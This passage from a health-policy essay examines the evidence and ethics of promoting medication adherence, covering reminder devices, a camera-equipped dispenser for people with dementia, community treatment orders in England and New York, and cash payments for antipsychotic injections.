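Both the dispenser and the home visits raised adherence well above usual care at every assessment. The dispenser had a large effect, 0.98 standard deviations. But neither symptoms nor everyday functioning differed significantly between the groups.

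This is a good result if the aim is to raise adherence by a similar amount without weekly therapist visits. Staff also contacted patients in that group when they missed doses, so the result does not show how much the device alone would improve adherence. A weekly visitor may also notice an empty fridge or a patient who has stopped washing, which a dispenser cannot detect.

### Gadgets by post and lotteries after a heart attack

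REMIND, reported in *Effect of Reminder Devices on Medication Adherence* (Choudhry and colleagues, 2017), tested much cheaper devices on a far larger scale. It randomised 53,480 Americans aged 18 to 64 who took one to three long-term medicines but had collected only 30% to 80% of their supply in the previous year. Patients received a device in the post or nothing. The main analysis, which left out people taking antidepressants, counted how many collected at least 80% of their supply over the next year.

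| Device | Collected at least 80% | Odds ratio compared with no device (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pillbox | 15.5% | 1.03 (0.95 to 1.13) |
| Cap with a digital timer | 15.1% | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09) |
| Bottle strip with a toggle for each dose | 16.3% | 0.94 (0.85 to 1.04) |
| No device | 15.1% | |

None of the devices made a detectable difference. The strip has the highest percentage but the lowest odds ratio, probably because the researchers divided patients into blocks by whether they took all their medication once a day, randomised them within each block, and adjusted the odds ratio for the blocks.

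*Study: Pillbox Gadgets Do Nothing to Improve Rx Adherence* (Lou, 2017) reports that 12% to 18% of people who received nothing reached the threshold, while the researchers had expected about 2%. This may be the most useful figure, because adherence rises and falls without any intervention. If the trial had only compared patients with their own past adherence, as Otsuka's main trial of MyCite did, all three gadgets would have appeared to work.

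Choudhry and colleagues suggest that a visual cue is too weak for people who have no routine for taking medicine, and that the devices did nothing to prompt refills. Many of the users they surveyed also had trouble getting the timer cap on and off. Another likely reason is that the researchers chose patients from refill records, so the trial probably included many people whose problem was not forgetting. In an editorial that Lou quotes, the physicians Ian Kronish and Nathalie Moise recommend asking patients, without judgement, about missed doses and the reasons for them.

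In the HeartStrong trial, Volpp and colleagues enrolled 1,509 people who had recently had a heart attack. *Systematic Review of RCTs Assessing the Effectiveness of mHealth Interventions* reports that the intervention group received up to four electronic bottles and could name a friend or relative as a supporter. An adviser tried to reach anyone who had not opened a bottle for six days. Participants also entered a daily lottery, which they could win only if they had taken their medicine. The prizes were $5 and $50, according to *Modeling lottery incentives for daily adherence*.

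After a year, the proportion of days covered was 80% with the intervention and 78% with usual care. Stricter and looser definitions gave differences of three and two percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Even if real, they would amount to only 7 to 11 extra days of medicine a year. *Opportunities for improving use of evidence‐based therapy* also reports no significant difference in clinical outcomes.

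A likely explanation is that people who have just had a heart attack and volunteer for a trial already have a strong reason to take their tablets. With the usual care group at 78%, the lottery could not add much, and the people who would have gained most may never have enrolled.

### Why a fuller record may not improve health

Some trials of electronic bottles raised adherence without improving patients' cholesterol or blood pressure. *A pilot randomized clinical trial of gamification to increase medication adherence* describes trials in which daily lotteries and daily texts each raised statin adherence by 13 to 19 percentage points but did not change LDL cholesterol, which statins lower. In another trial, an electronic bottle combined with incentives raised adherence to blood pressure tablets but had no effect on blood pressure.

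People may have opened the bottle without taking the tablet. A lottery that pays for openings gives them a reason to do so, and even honest participants may become more careful about using the bottle than about taking the medicine.

The other possibility is that people did take more tablets, but not enough to have a measurable effect. Suppose a statin taken every day lowers someone's LDL cholesterol by 60 mg/dL, and its effect is proportional to the number of doses taken. Taking an additional 16% of the doses would then lower it by about 10 mg/dL, which a small trial could easily miss. Both explanations fit the results, and a trial would need to measure blood levels of the drug as well as bottle openings to tell them apart.

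*The use of combined remote electronic monitoring and blood concentrations of antipsychotics* compared dispenser records with blood levels in 55 outpatients with schizophrenia and related disorders. During a week of monitoring, only 7.3% of them appeared to take less than 80% of their doses, based on the dispenser records. But blood levels of the drug changed by more than 30% in 25.4% of patients. This makes a record of openings a poor guide to how much drug is in the blood. It doesn't prove that patients opened the dispenser and threw the tablets away, because illness, smoking and the timing of a blood test can also shift drug levels.

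Some patients in Velligan's trial may already have been taking enough medicine to get its full effect on their symptoms. Antipsychotics also prevent relapses, but nine months may have been too short to show a reduction in relapses among 142 people.

Reminders can work when the patient wants them and timing matters. *Intake reminders are effective in enhancing adherence to direct oral anticoagulants* reports a trial in people taking drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke. Every participant had a pillbox and a session with a pharmacist, and each spent one period with an alarm and another without it, so the trial could isolate the alarm's effect. Participants chose when it sounded. The main outcome was whether they took doses on time, rather than whether they had fewer strokes.

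### When the record is wrong

In one reported incident, a study participant quit after an electronic monitor's record led to a false accusation of missing doses. One case does not show how often this happens, but the conditions for it are common.

Denhaerynck, Schäfer-Keller and colleagues (2008), in *Examining assumptions regarding valid electronic monitoring of medication therapy*, argue that a bottle's record is a valid measure of someone's habits only if the equipment works, each opening corresponds to a dose, and the monitoring doesn't change how the person behaves. The equipment often fails outside a laboratory. *Acceptability and feasibility of long-term, real-time electronic adherence monitoring* reports on young Kenyan women taking HIV prevention drugs. The signal confirming that a monitor was working was missing on 6% of days at one site and 18% at the other. At the second site,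 36% of the women who used a monitor never brought it back for battery maintenance.

A gap in a bottle's record can therefore mislead in the same way as a missing reading from an ingestible sensor, and most alarms may be false when the patient rarely misses a dose. Researchers can reduce the harm from false alarms by treating the patient's account as evidence. *Accuracy and concordance of measurement methods to assess non-adherence after renal transplantation* used patients' diaries to correct faulty pillbox data.

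A clinic or family could likewise correct the record when the device was at fault. But an old man whose daughter controls the dispenser cannot stop using it as easily as an insulted volunteer can leave a study, and she may still suspect him after the faulty battery is replaced.

### An AI-assisted dispenser for people with memory loss

*A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors* (Basapur et al., 2026) describes a dispenser made by HiDO Technologies, a Californian company. A radio tag in the cap of each medicine container carries the drug's details and schedule. When a dose is due, the dispenser sends a reminder, and the person unlocks it by looking into two cameras that recognise their face. It then releases the tablets and films the person taking them. Relatives and clinicians can receive alerts.

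HiDO's design relies on habits, which Alzheimer's disease often damages long after it damages memory for events. Someone who can't remember breakfast may still brush their teeth without prompting. Repeating the same short steps is meant to make taking tablets equally automatic.

Basapur and colleagues tested the dispenser in a clinic with 35 pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia and a caregiver. All 35 pairs dispensed a dose at least once. Vitamin C stood in for the medicine and nobody swallowed it, so the test could not show whether the cameras reliably detect swallowing. On a standard usability scale, where 68 is the benchmark for above average, the first 15 pairs gave a mean score of 79.0 and the next 20 gave 63.3. Basapur and colleagues describe both scores as above average, but the second is below their own benchmark. HiDO's chief executive and chief technology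 officer co-wrote the paper.

A randomised trial of the device began in May 2026. HiDO sponsors the trial, which the University of California, Davis, lists as *Improve Medication Safety for People Living with Dementia*. It will enrol 50 people aged 65 or over who have dementia and take at least two medicines, including one for dementia symptoms. Participants must score 15 to 22 out of 30 on a common cognitive test, or in a similar range on another, because people with lower scores may be unable to use the device alone.

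Each participant also needs a study partner, such as a spouse or adult child, who agrees to receive alerts about missed doses. People who would accept the dispenser but not the alerts cannot join. Caregivers can see the videos and the adherence record on a web dashboard.

The trial's stated hypothesis is that the device will improve adherence, but the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026) lists two measures of cognition as the primary outcomes. One is a test of memory, language and related abilities, and the other is a questionnaire about everyday thinking. It is good that the trial measures more than adherence, but it is probably too small to detect an effect on either cognitive measure. With 25 people in each group, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. Donepezil, a common dementia drug, usually has a smaller effect than that, even compared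 with a placebo. Participants will also know which group they are in, which could influence their answers to the questionnaire.

UC Davis lists a second trial, not yet open, that should be more informative. It will follow 120 people for a year, measuring adherence as the main outcome and also recording hospital stays, emergency visits and caregiver burden. Only one group will have cameras, so the researchers will need a measure of adherence that works equally well in both groups.

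Before randomisation in the first trial, a pharmacist reviews every participant's medicines, and the prescriber must stop or justify any that are unsafe for that person. This matters because a machine that delivers every dose on time will also deliver a drug the person should no longer be taking.

### Consent when a relative buys the device

The first trial requires participants to show, on a checklist, that they have the capacity to consent or assent. Assent is the agreement of someone who can't give legally valid consent, perhaps because they understand that the machine will dispense their tablets but not where the videos go. The rule seems to allow such a person to take part, presumably with someone else's permission. In the earlier usability study, both members of every pair gave written consent after staff asked them to explain the study in their own words.

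A family that buys a dispenser does not have to follow any such procedure. The buyer's interests also differ from the user's. A daughter who lives two hours away may want the camera so that she can stop phoning every evening, while her father might accept a reminder but hate her watching him in his dressing gown. Her exhaustion is a legitimate reason to look for help, but it does not settle whether he should be filmed.

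Many people in the early stages of dementia can make this decision themselves if someone explains it simply and at a good time of day. Some will want the device. One participant in the usability study said, "It helps you feel you're still in control of your medications."

If he lacks the capacity to decide, paying for the machine does not in itself give someone the right to decide for him. In England, a relative can consent to an adult's treatment only with a formal power of attorney or a court appointment. Otherwise, those caring for him must act in his best interests. They must consider his past and present wishes and whether something less restrictive would work. Many US states let close relatives decide without a court order, usually based on what the person would have chosen. A man who always kept his bank statements from his children, for example, would probably not have chosen a camera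 that sends them reports.

His present reaction also matters, even when someone else has consented for him. He may agree on Monday and forget by Thursday, so the family needs to explain the device again and watch how he responds. If he keeps unplugging it or hangs a tea towel over the cameras, he is probably objecting, even if he cannot say why. In research, English law generally requires researchers to stop doing something if a participant without capacity appears to object to it, unless it protects the person from harm.

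A person who misses a dose may have forgotten it or refused it, so a relative who receives an alert should find out why the dose was missed before urging the person to take it.

### Medicine hidden in food

Families and care homes sometimes crush tablets into jam or yoghurt when a person with dementia refuses them. This practice, called covert medication, removes choice more completely than a locked dispenser does, because a person who does not know the drug is there cannot refuse it.

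English guidance for care homes forbids hiding medicine from a resident who has the capacity to decide about it. Before hiding medicine from a resident who lacks capacity, staff should hold a best-interests meeting, normally with the prescriber, a pharmacist and a relative or advocate. They then agree a plan and review it regularly. The pharmacist attends partly because crushing some tablets releases the whole dose at once. In a 2016 case, the Court of Protection, which decides matters for people who lack capacity, treated covert medication as a serious interference with private life that needs safeguards and regular review.

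Using a visible dispenser is more honest than hiding medicine, because the person can see the device and can leave the tablets in the tray. But its use becomes partly covert if the family says the camera is a clock, or lets the person believe that nobody else sees the recordings. The medicine is still visible, but the person cannot object to monitoring that the family has hidden.

The care home procedure would be excessive for every pillbox with an alarm. A shorter version seems reasonable for a locked dispenser that films, when the person using it can't consent. It would consist of a conversation with the prescriber about which medicines justify this much intrusion, and a date to review the decision. The decision may differ between drugs, since missing an epilepsy drug can cause a seizure within days, whereas a statin may offer little to someone with advanced dementia.

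The evidence gives families little reason to override a refusal. McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *Interventions can improve medication habits in patients with dementia* summarises a 2017 systematic review that found these interventions improved how people with dementia took their medicine but not their health. If a man refuses his statin every morning, his doctor could consider stopping it before his family buys a machine to make sure he takes it.

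## Medication required by a court or hospital order

An adult living at home can normally refuse a medicine without legal consequence. A community treatment order, known in US law as assisted outpatient treatment, limits that freedom by requiring a person with serious mental illness to follow psychiatric treatment while living outside hospital. About 75 jurisdictions have such a law, according to *Community Treatment Orders in Australia in the Context of International Literature*.

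Burns and Molodynski (2014), in *Community treatment orders*, describe the typical patient on these orders as a man with schizophrenia and several past admissions, who is more likely to neglect himself than to hurt anyone. Most orders require him to take medication and stay in regular contact with a clinical team. They usually don't allow anyone to force medication on him at home. If he refuses, the team may be able to bring him to hospital, and that possibility puts pressure on him to comply.

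### Making and enforcing an order in England

An English order does not involve a court, and only a patient already detained in hospital for treatment can receive one. The psychiatrist in charge proposes it, and an approved mental health professional, usually a social worker, must agree in writing. Under the *Mental Health Act 1983*, the patient must have a mental disorder that makes treatment appropriate, and must need the treatment for his own health or safety or to protect others. It must be possible to treat him outside hospital, but the psychiatrist must need the power to recall him. The Act does not require anyone to show that he lacks the capacity to refuse.

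A community treatment order sets conditions, such as taking medication, living at a particular address or attending appointments. Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2013), in *Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)*, explain that it lasts up to six months at first. The psychiatrist can renew it for another six months and then for a year at a time, and a tribunal can end it.

Suppose the patient stops taking his tablets in week ten. Under the *Mental Health Act 1983*, his psychiatrist can recall him to hospital in writing if he needs treatment there and someone would be at risk of harm otherwise. The psychiatrist may take the missed tablets into account, but they are not sufficient grounds for recall. The psychiatrist can, however, recall him solely for missing an examination needed to renew the order. The hospital can hold him for up to 72 hours and, within limits, treat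 him without his consent. He then either goes home on the same order or, if the psychiatrist revokes it, becomes a detained patient again.

A psychiatrist who tells a patient "take these or you're going back in" overstates the law unless the other grounds for recall to hospital are met. If they aren't, the warning is coercive by Wertheimer's test. Many patients probably can't tell an accurate warning from an overstated one.

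### A judge's order in New York

In New York, a judge makes the order under Kendra's Law, named after Kendra Webdale, whom a mentally ill man pushed in front of a subway train in 1999. HMP Global Learning Network's *AOT cost effectiveness study stirs national debate* says the man, Andrew Goldstein, had been seeking treatment. A law for people who refuse treatment may not have helped him.

Close relatives, people who live with the patient, psychiatrists, hospital directors and some officials can petition the court. Newsday's *NYS bolsters involuntary commitment of mentally ill in police stops* reports that New York has added domestic partners. A doctor who has recently examined the person must give evidence. The judge must find that the person is unlikely to live safely in the community without supervision and unlikely to accept treatment voluntarily. The person must also have a history of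 stopping treatment that led to at least two stays in a hospital or a prison mental health unit within three years, or to serious violence, attempted violence or threats of it within four years.

If the person refuses treatment and persuasion fails, a doctor who thinks the person may need admission can have them taken to hospital. Staff may hold them for up to 72 hours for an examination, and can keep them longer only under the ordinary rules for involuntary admission. Refusing the medicine is not contempt of court, and the order does not authorise anyone to inject it by force.

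The New York State Office of Mental Health's *New York State Announces Statewide Enhancements to Improve Assisted Outpatient Treatment* describes standardised "Enhanced Voluntary Agreements" as an alternative to a court order, so some people never go before a judge. Such an agreement is a real offer to someone who would probably lose in court. It is less voluntary than its name suggests when the person signing doesn't meet the criteria for an order but believes that a judge would rule against them.

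### Tighter rules in England, wider powers in the United States

English clinicians made 6,575 new orders in 2024–25, according to NHS Digital's *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2024-25* (2025). The rate among Black or Black British people was 61.3 per 100,000, about eight times the rate of 7.5 among white people. *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25*, by the regulator CQC, reports that Black people were detained at nearly four times the rate of white people. Only detained patients can receive an order, so more frequent detention probably explains part of the gap but not all of it.

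*Spotlight on upcoming Mental Health Act changes* (Weatherill, Kingston and Eastwood-Jackson, 2026) explains that this disparity was one reason a parliamentary committee recommended abolishing orders for patients detained under civil powers. Parliament tightened the criteria instead. Under the *Mental Health Act 2025*, a psychiatrist will have to conclude that serious harm may occur without treatment, and that the harm is grave and likely enough to make treatment necessary. The psychiatrist who will look after the patient in the community must also agree to the order. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) says that a tribunal will be able to recommend that the clinician reconsider a particular condition. This might let a patient challenge a medication requirement without contesting the whole order.

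These reforms have not changed practice yet, and Weatherill and colleagues expect them to start in 2028 or 2029. A few provisions took effect in February 2026, but none of those listed in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* changes the criteria for community orders.

New York has moved in the other direction. The NYC Mayor's Office (2025) welcomed a state budget that clarified that people who cannot meet their basic needs count as a danger to themselves, which can justify taking them to hospital. A state official quoted in Capitol Pressroom's *Mental health advocates, lawmakers debate involuntary commitment expansion* said 43 other states had similar standards. The budget also gave counties another $16.5 million for Kendra's Law. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order encouraging wider use of civil commitment for homeless people with mental illness.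 These measures mostly concern hospital admission, but they make it easier to detain someone who stops treatment in the community.

### Three randomised trials

Researchers have tested community orders in three randomised trials, and none found that they reduced readmission overall.

| Trial | Patients on an order | Comparison group | Readmission over about a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 129 | 135 released from their orders | No significant difference |
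| New York City | 78 | 64 offered intensive voluntary services | No difference |
| OCTET, England | 166 | 167 on short leave from hospital | 36% in both groups |

In the North Carolina trial, everyone had a case manager, and the two groups differed only in whether the court order remained in force. People whose orders lasted at least 180 days had about 57% fewer admissions than the comparison group and spent 20 fewer days in hospital. Burns and colleagues cite readmission rates of 48% and 32% from this trial, apparently for the comparison group and the people on long orders, respectively. But the benefit appeared only among people who also received frequent care, averaging more than seven contacts a month.

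The trial did not randomise patients to long orders, so this result is weaker than it looks. Clinicians tended to renew orders for patients with less insight and poorer adherence, which should have made long orders look worse. But patients who soon returned to hospital may have had less chance to reach 180 days under an order, which would make long orders look better. In a month-by-month analysis of the whole group, adjusted for patients' characteristics, the odds of admission were also lower with an order, at 0.64 times the odds without one. The North Carolina trial is therefore less negative than its main comparison suggests.

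The New York trial was small, and the Treatment Advocacy Center's *AOT Research Summary* (2023) points out that the authorities barely enforced the orders. The center campaigns for wider use of such orders, but its criticism is fair. A researcher involved in the trial gave HMP Global Learning Network another explanation for the result, that both groups received intensive services.

OCTET is the largest of the three and has the clearest result. Of 166 patients on orders, 59 returned to hospital within a year, compared with 60 of the 167 on leave. The relative risk was 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.33. Symptoms and social functioning did not differ either. Yet patients assigned to orders spent a median of 255 days under some form of compulsion during the year, compared with 102 days in the other group.

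OCTET compared a long period of compulsion with a short one, rather than with freedom, because doctors can also recall patients who are on hospital leave. About a quarter of patients did not follow their assigned route, including 40 in the leave group who moved to an order. When Burns and Molodynski excluded such cases, the readmission rates were 35% with an order and 39% without. The difference was still not significant, though patients on orders spent less time in hospital.

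OCTET's confidence interval includes a fall in readmissions of up to a quarter, so Burns and Molodynski's conclusion that orders have no effect over a year is too strong. Pooling all three trials gives a relative risk of readmission of 0.98, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.16. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Assisted Outpatient Treatment* reports the corresponding estimate that 142 people would have to be under an order to prevent one readmission. That estimate is uncertain because the pooled interval also includes an increase in readmissions. The only apparent benefit in the pooled trials was that people on orders were less often victims of crime, and the evidence for it is low quality.

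### Whether the trials tested the right patients

Curtis (2014), in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, argues that the patients in the trial were not those who might have benefited, and that their psychiatrists probably didn't use the orders assertively. The first point has some merit, because Burns and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians kept some patients out of the trial and put them straight on orders, especially when families had strong views. If those patients would have benefited most, the trial would have underestimated the benefit.

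The second point, that nobody used the power, is weaker. *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years* (Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues, 2016) followed 198 OCTET patients who had been on orders and found that psychiatrists had recalled 40% of them, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. A longer follow-up, summarised in the National Elf Service's *Community treatment orders still don't work at 36 months*, still found no benefit after three years.

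Non-randomised studies are more favourable, particularly those from New York. People there used more mental health services after starting court-ordered treatment, and fewer were arrested, according to Social Work Today (2013). But Burns and Molodynski point out that intensive case management was at first available only to people on orders. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the court order from that of weekly visits by a case manager. *The epistemic challenges of CTOs* cites other studies in which orders may have shortened hospital stays, increased clinical contact or reduced deaths from preventable physical illness.

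A 2026 study from New South Wales, *Factors influencing the outcomes of Community Treatment Orders*, compared 5,506 people discharged on orders with 9,761 similar patients. Overall, orders made no significant difference to the odds of readmission (odds ratio 1.06), and people on them spent more days in hospital. Among people with non-affective psychosis, which includes schizophrenia, those on orders had one-third lower odds of readmission (odds ratio 0.67).

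This result could be consistent with OCTET's. If 36% of patients would otherwise return to hospital, an odds ratio of 0.67 would reduce that to about 27%. That is a relative risk of 0.76, just inside OCTET's interval, so a real benefit of that size is possible. However, the researchers matched patients on age, gender and date of discharge, so the groups may still have differed in illness severity or support at home.

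Systematic reviews have not settled whether compulsory community treatment works. Barnett, Matthews and colleagues (2018), in *Compulsory community treatment to reduce readmission to hospital*, reviewed randomised and non-randomised research. *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders* reports that they found no consistent evidence, across 41 studies, of fewer readmissions or shorter stays. The most recent review, by Kisely, Bull and Gill (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effect of community treatment orders*, looked at aggression and crime. According to Psychiatry at the Margins, it found no significant benefit for these outcomes, which matters because politicians often justify these laws by pointing to violent attacks.

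A trial could resolve some of these disagreements if it gave both groups the same services and enrolled the patients whom clinicians most want on orders. It would answer Curtis's objection and could also test the suggestion in *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions* that any benefit comes mainly from the duty an order places on services. If that is right, a government could guarantee the visits without compelling patients.

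Research cannot establish how many prevented admissions would justify a year of compulsion, or whether a person who understands the risks should be free to refuse medication. Someone could accept the New South Wales result and still oppose orders, or accept OCTET and still support them for the sake of exhausted families.

### Why clinicians prefer injections

Clinicians usually secure adherence under an order with a long-acting injection. A nurse injects an antipsychotic into a muscle, and the drug enters the blood slowly over two weeks to several months, depending on the product. The patient cannot hide it in his cheek or throw it away. If he misses an appointment, the team knows that day, and because the drug level falls gradually, they have time to find him and talk to him.

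For these patients, an injection makes most of the monitoring technology unnecessary because there are no tablets to count and no lid, camera or patch to check. The injection also lets the psychiatrist rule out missed doses as the cause of a relapse.

A patient gives up more control with a long-acting injection than with tablets. If the injection makes him restless or drowsy, he can't stop the drug the next morning, and it may take weeks or months to leave his body. He can refuse the next injection, and nobody may hold him down for it at home, but the clinic will know immediately.

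Knowing that a patient has received a drug doesn't guarantee better health, and the randomised trials that Stoychev and colleagues cite found no clear advantage for injections over tablets in preventing relapse. Injections are still a sensible choice for a patient who prefers one appointment a month to a daily tablet, but the evidence is less persuasive as a reason to impose them on someone who objects.

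### How patients experience an order

The trials suggest, though not conclusively, that orders make people feel more coerced. In North Carolina, orders were associated with more perceived coercion and less autonomy. Across the three trials, patients on orders were 1.3 times as likely to report coercion (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.71). The difference may be limited partly because comparison patients had also been in hospital against their will, and those in OCTET were still under compulsion at first.

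Patients' views vary. Some prefer an order to a longer stay in hospital, according to *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions*, but this doesn't show that they would choose an order over voluntary care. Leah Harris, a campaigner interviewed for Pacific Standard's *Your Pills Are Spying on You*, describes an extreme case of compulsion in which staff collected her mother in a van and injected her by force. Harris says her mother "never got better" and lived with daily humiliation.

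One fear is that people treated this way will avoid psychiatrists afterwards. Burns, Yeeles and colleagues, in *Effect of increased compulsion on readmission to hospital*, examined this in OCTET's patients over three years. They found no evidence that more compulsion led patients to disengage from services or that it reduced readmission. The first finding is mildly reassuring, but attendance is a poor measure of trust, because patients can be recalled to hospital for missing appointments and may attend every month while telling their psychiatrist nothing.

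The people with the strongest objections may also be missing from the research. Ninety-one of the 442 people assessed for OCTET refused to take part, and another 43 refused the interview at twelve months. Burns and Molodynski found that changes of consultant were another obstacle to trust. Fewer than a quarter of the patients had the same consultant all year, and some had five. A patient whose order requires him to keep seeing his clinical team may therefore still not have a psychiatrist who knows him.

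### A sensor as a condition of release

When the digital antipsychotic MyCite reached the US market, critics expected courts to take an interest in it. STAT's *A 'Smart Pill' for Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder Raises Tricky Ethical Questions* (2017) warned that consent means something different when a patient gives it in exchange for freedom, custody of a child or a lighter sentence. In Pacific Standard, the disability rights lawyer Shain Neumeier feared that proof of missed doses could delay someone's parole or discharge from hospital.

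Neither article reports a court accepting or requiring the tablet, and both describe what might happen. MyCite is no longer sold, so the question now applies to whatever replaces it.

There is a reasonable case for letting a patient propose a sensor. A man who hates needles might offer to take tablets at home and wear a patch that shows he has taken them. If the hospital has lawful grounds to keep him, the sensor gives him a new option. It could also help someone who takes a medicine without a long-acting injectable form, such as clozapine, although blood tests can already show whether a patient has been taking clozapine.

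The case for the patch is much weaker when the judge proposes it. If the grounds for detention no longer apply, the person is entitled to leave, and making the patch a condition of release is a threat. The record is also unsuitable as proof of a breach, because most blank entries can be doses that the patient took, as in the earlier example of a reliable patient. In a clinic, a false blank might lead to a phone call, but under a court order it could help send someone back to a locked ward.

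Otsuka's terms let patients end their psychiatrist's access to their data at any time. A court condition would leave that contractual right in place but penalize patients for using it. In England, a psychiatrist could perhaps make wearing the patch a condition of a community treatment order, since conditions may be set to ensure that the patient receives treatment. Removing the patch would not be enough to justify recall to hospital, but the psychiatrist could consider it when deciding whether to recall the patient. For most antipsychotics, a court that wants to be certain the patient receives the drug can already rely on an injection, which doesn't depend on the patient keeping a phone charged.

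### Disability rights and lost capacity

The most fundamental objection to these orders is that they violate patients' rights, even if they work. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and disability cannot justify taking away someone's liberty. In 2014, the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that forced psychiatric treatment violates it. The committee wants governments to help people make their own decisions instead of appointing others to decide for them. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention, but the United States has only signed it.

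The blog Critical Psychiatry (2025) calls England's reform a missed opportunity because it tightens the criteria for compulsory treatment in the community, whereas following World Health Organization and UN guidance would have meant abolishing such treatment.

The main argument on the other side is that some people temporarily lose the ability to decide. Suppose a woman refuses an antipsychotic because she believes her dead brother has forbidden it. When she is well, she takes the drug and is glad to. Accepting her refusal would protect a choice that, next month, she may not recognise as her own. Doctors already treat people with delirium on similar grounds, and it would be odd to deny her the same help because her illness is psychiatric.

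This argument doesn't justify orders for people who have capacity. An English order can require a competent man with schizophrenia to take medication, even though a competent man with cancer can refuse chemotherapy that would save his life. Beaglehole and Tennant (2023) note in *Compulsory community treatment orders (CTOs)* that orders override refusal even when patients may not be acutely unwell. Elsewhere, the law often allows an order only if the patient lacks capacity, according to *Immigrant, racialised and ethno-culturally diverse communities and community treatment orders*.

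John Dawson, one of OCTET's researchers, and George Szmukler proposed in 2006 that a single law based on capacity should cover both physical and mental illness. Northern Ireland passed such a law in 2016 but has not fully brought it into force. England's 2025 Act moves partway toward this approach for detained patients. If a patient with capacity refuses a medicine, doctors will generally need a compelling reason to give it, meaning that no suitable alternative exists or that he has refused the alternatives too. An independent doctor must confirm the decision. The patient will still be unable to veto all treatment, but his psychiatrist will generally have to offer any appropriate drug he is willing to accept before imposing one he has refused.

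The two sides still disagree about patients who lack capacity. The argument for overriding their refusal is strongest if the treatment is likely to help them, but the trials are least informative about these patients. OCTET enrolled only people who could give informed consent, and its researchers turned away nine who lacked the capacity to do so.

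## Cash for patients, conditions on coverage and ratings for insurers

A health service that cannot force someone to take medication at home can still offer them money to accept it. An insurer may stop paying for a treatment that a patient doesn't use enough, and the US government pays some insurers more when their members refill prescriptions on time. Under Wertheimer's test, whether any of these arrangements is a threat depends on what a person who refuses was already entitled to.

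### Fifteen pounds an injection

The main English trial of paying patients to take their medication first reported results in 2013. Priebe, Bremner and Pavlickova (2016), in *Discontinuing financial incentives for adherence to antipsychotic depot medication*, restate those results and follow the patients for two years after the payments ended. The trial included 141 people, most with schizophrenia, from 73 community mental health teams. All had received 75% or less of their prescribed long-acting antipsychotic injections over four months.

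The researchers randomised teams rather than individual patients. In one group of teams, patients received £15 for each injection they accepted over a year, up to £60 in any four weeks according to the trial registry ISRCTN. The other teams offered only usual care.

| | Paid group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Injections received before the trial | 69% | 67% |
| Injections received during the year of payments | 85% | 71% |
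| Injections received in the next 6 months | 71% | 77% |
| Injections received in the following 18 months | 68% | 74% |
| Patients admitted to a psychiatric hospital during the year of payments | 19% | 24% |
| Patients admitted in the last 18 months of follow-up | 31% | 17% |

After statistical adjustment, payment raised adherence by 11.5 percentage points (confidence interval 3.9 to 19.0). For someone on fortnightly injections, that is about three more injections a year. The injection record is more reliable than the log from an electronic bottle, because a patient cannot collect £15 without having the injection.

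The clinical benefit is less clear. Hospital admissions, suicide attempts, violence and arrests were similar in the two groups during the year of payments, though the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. Paid patients rated their quality of life higher. The Mental Elf, a blog about mental health research, suggests that the extra income may be the main reason. This is plausible, since nearly all the patients were living on benefits and someone on fortnightly injections could receive £390 a year.

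Adherence fell back to roughly its starting level within six months of the last payment. It was slightly lower than in the comparison group, but chance could explain the difference. Only 99 of the 141 patients had adherence figures both from before the trial and from those six months.

The later hospital admissions are more troubling. In the last 18 months, 24 of 77 paid patients were admitted to hospital, compared with 10 of 60 others. Priebe and colleagues did not test this difference because the trial was too small. A rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.05, before allowing for the randomisation by team. This is weak evidence of harm, but a good reason to plan how payments will end before starting them.

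Paying for each injection may also have unintentionally encouraged patients to have more injections than they would otherwise have chosen. A patient who moved from fortnightly to four-weekly injections would lose half their payments. Over the study, the share of patients on four-weekly injections rose from 24% to 37% in the comparison group but stayed at about 17% in the paid group.

A flat monthly payment avoids this problem. *Medical and social costs after using financial incentives to improve medication adherence* (Noordraven, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2018) describes a Dutch trial that paid patients €30 a month for a year if they accepted their injections. The same team found no sign that payment weakened patients' own motivation (*The effect of financial incentives on patients' motivation for treatment*, 2018). Most of the paid Dutch patients kept up their improved adherence after the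 money stopped, according to *Ethical acceptability of offering financial incentives for taking antipsychotic depot medication*, but others slipped back. The English and Dutch results conflict here, so a clinic can't assume that a year of payments will create a lasting habit.

### Whether paying poor patients exploits them

The £15 counts as an offer under Wertheimer's test because treatment on the National Health Service stayed free and a patient who turned down an injection lost nothing he already had. It would not count as an offer if a team took the money out of support it already owed him. A patient on a community treatment order would be paid by people who can also recall him to hospital, so he might accept the injection for reasons that have little to do with the £15.

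An offer can still exploit someone, meaning take unfair advantage of them, even if they agree freely and gain something. A well-paid patient would hardly notice £15, but it could buy several meals for someone on benefits, so the offer puts the most pressure on the poorest people. They also take on the drug's risks, such as weight gain and restlessness, and the drug stays in the body for weeks after they have spent the money.

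One reply is that withdrawing the offer leaves the patient just as poor and takes away an option he may want. This is convincing if the injection is good for him. But if a hospital paid people to take a drug mainly to save money on beds, it would be using their poverty for its own benefit, even if they welcomed the cash. This reply therefore depends on how much the treatment helps the patient, and the English trial did not show that the extra injections kept people out of hospital.

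Keeping the payment small makes it easier to refuse, but it also makes the bargain look less fair, because the patient accepts the same side effects for less money. Changing the amount cannot meet both concerns. It matters more that the team finds out why the patient has been missing injections. If the drug makes him too drowsy to work, £15 may only persuade him to put up with the drowsiness, when he needs a lower dose or a different drug.

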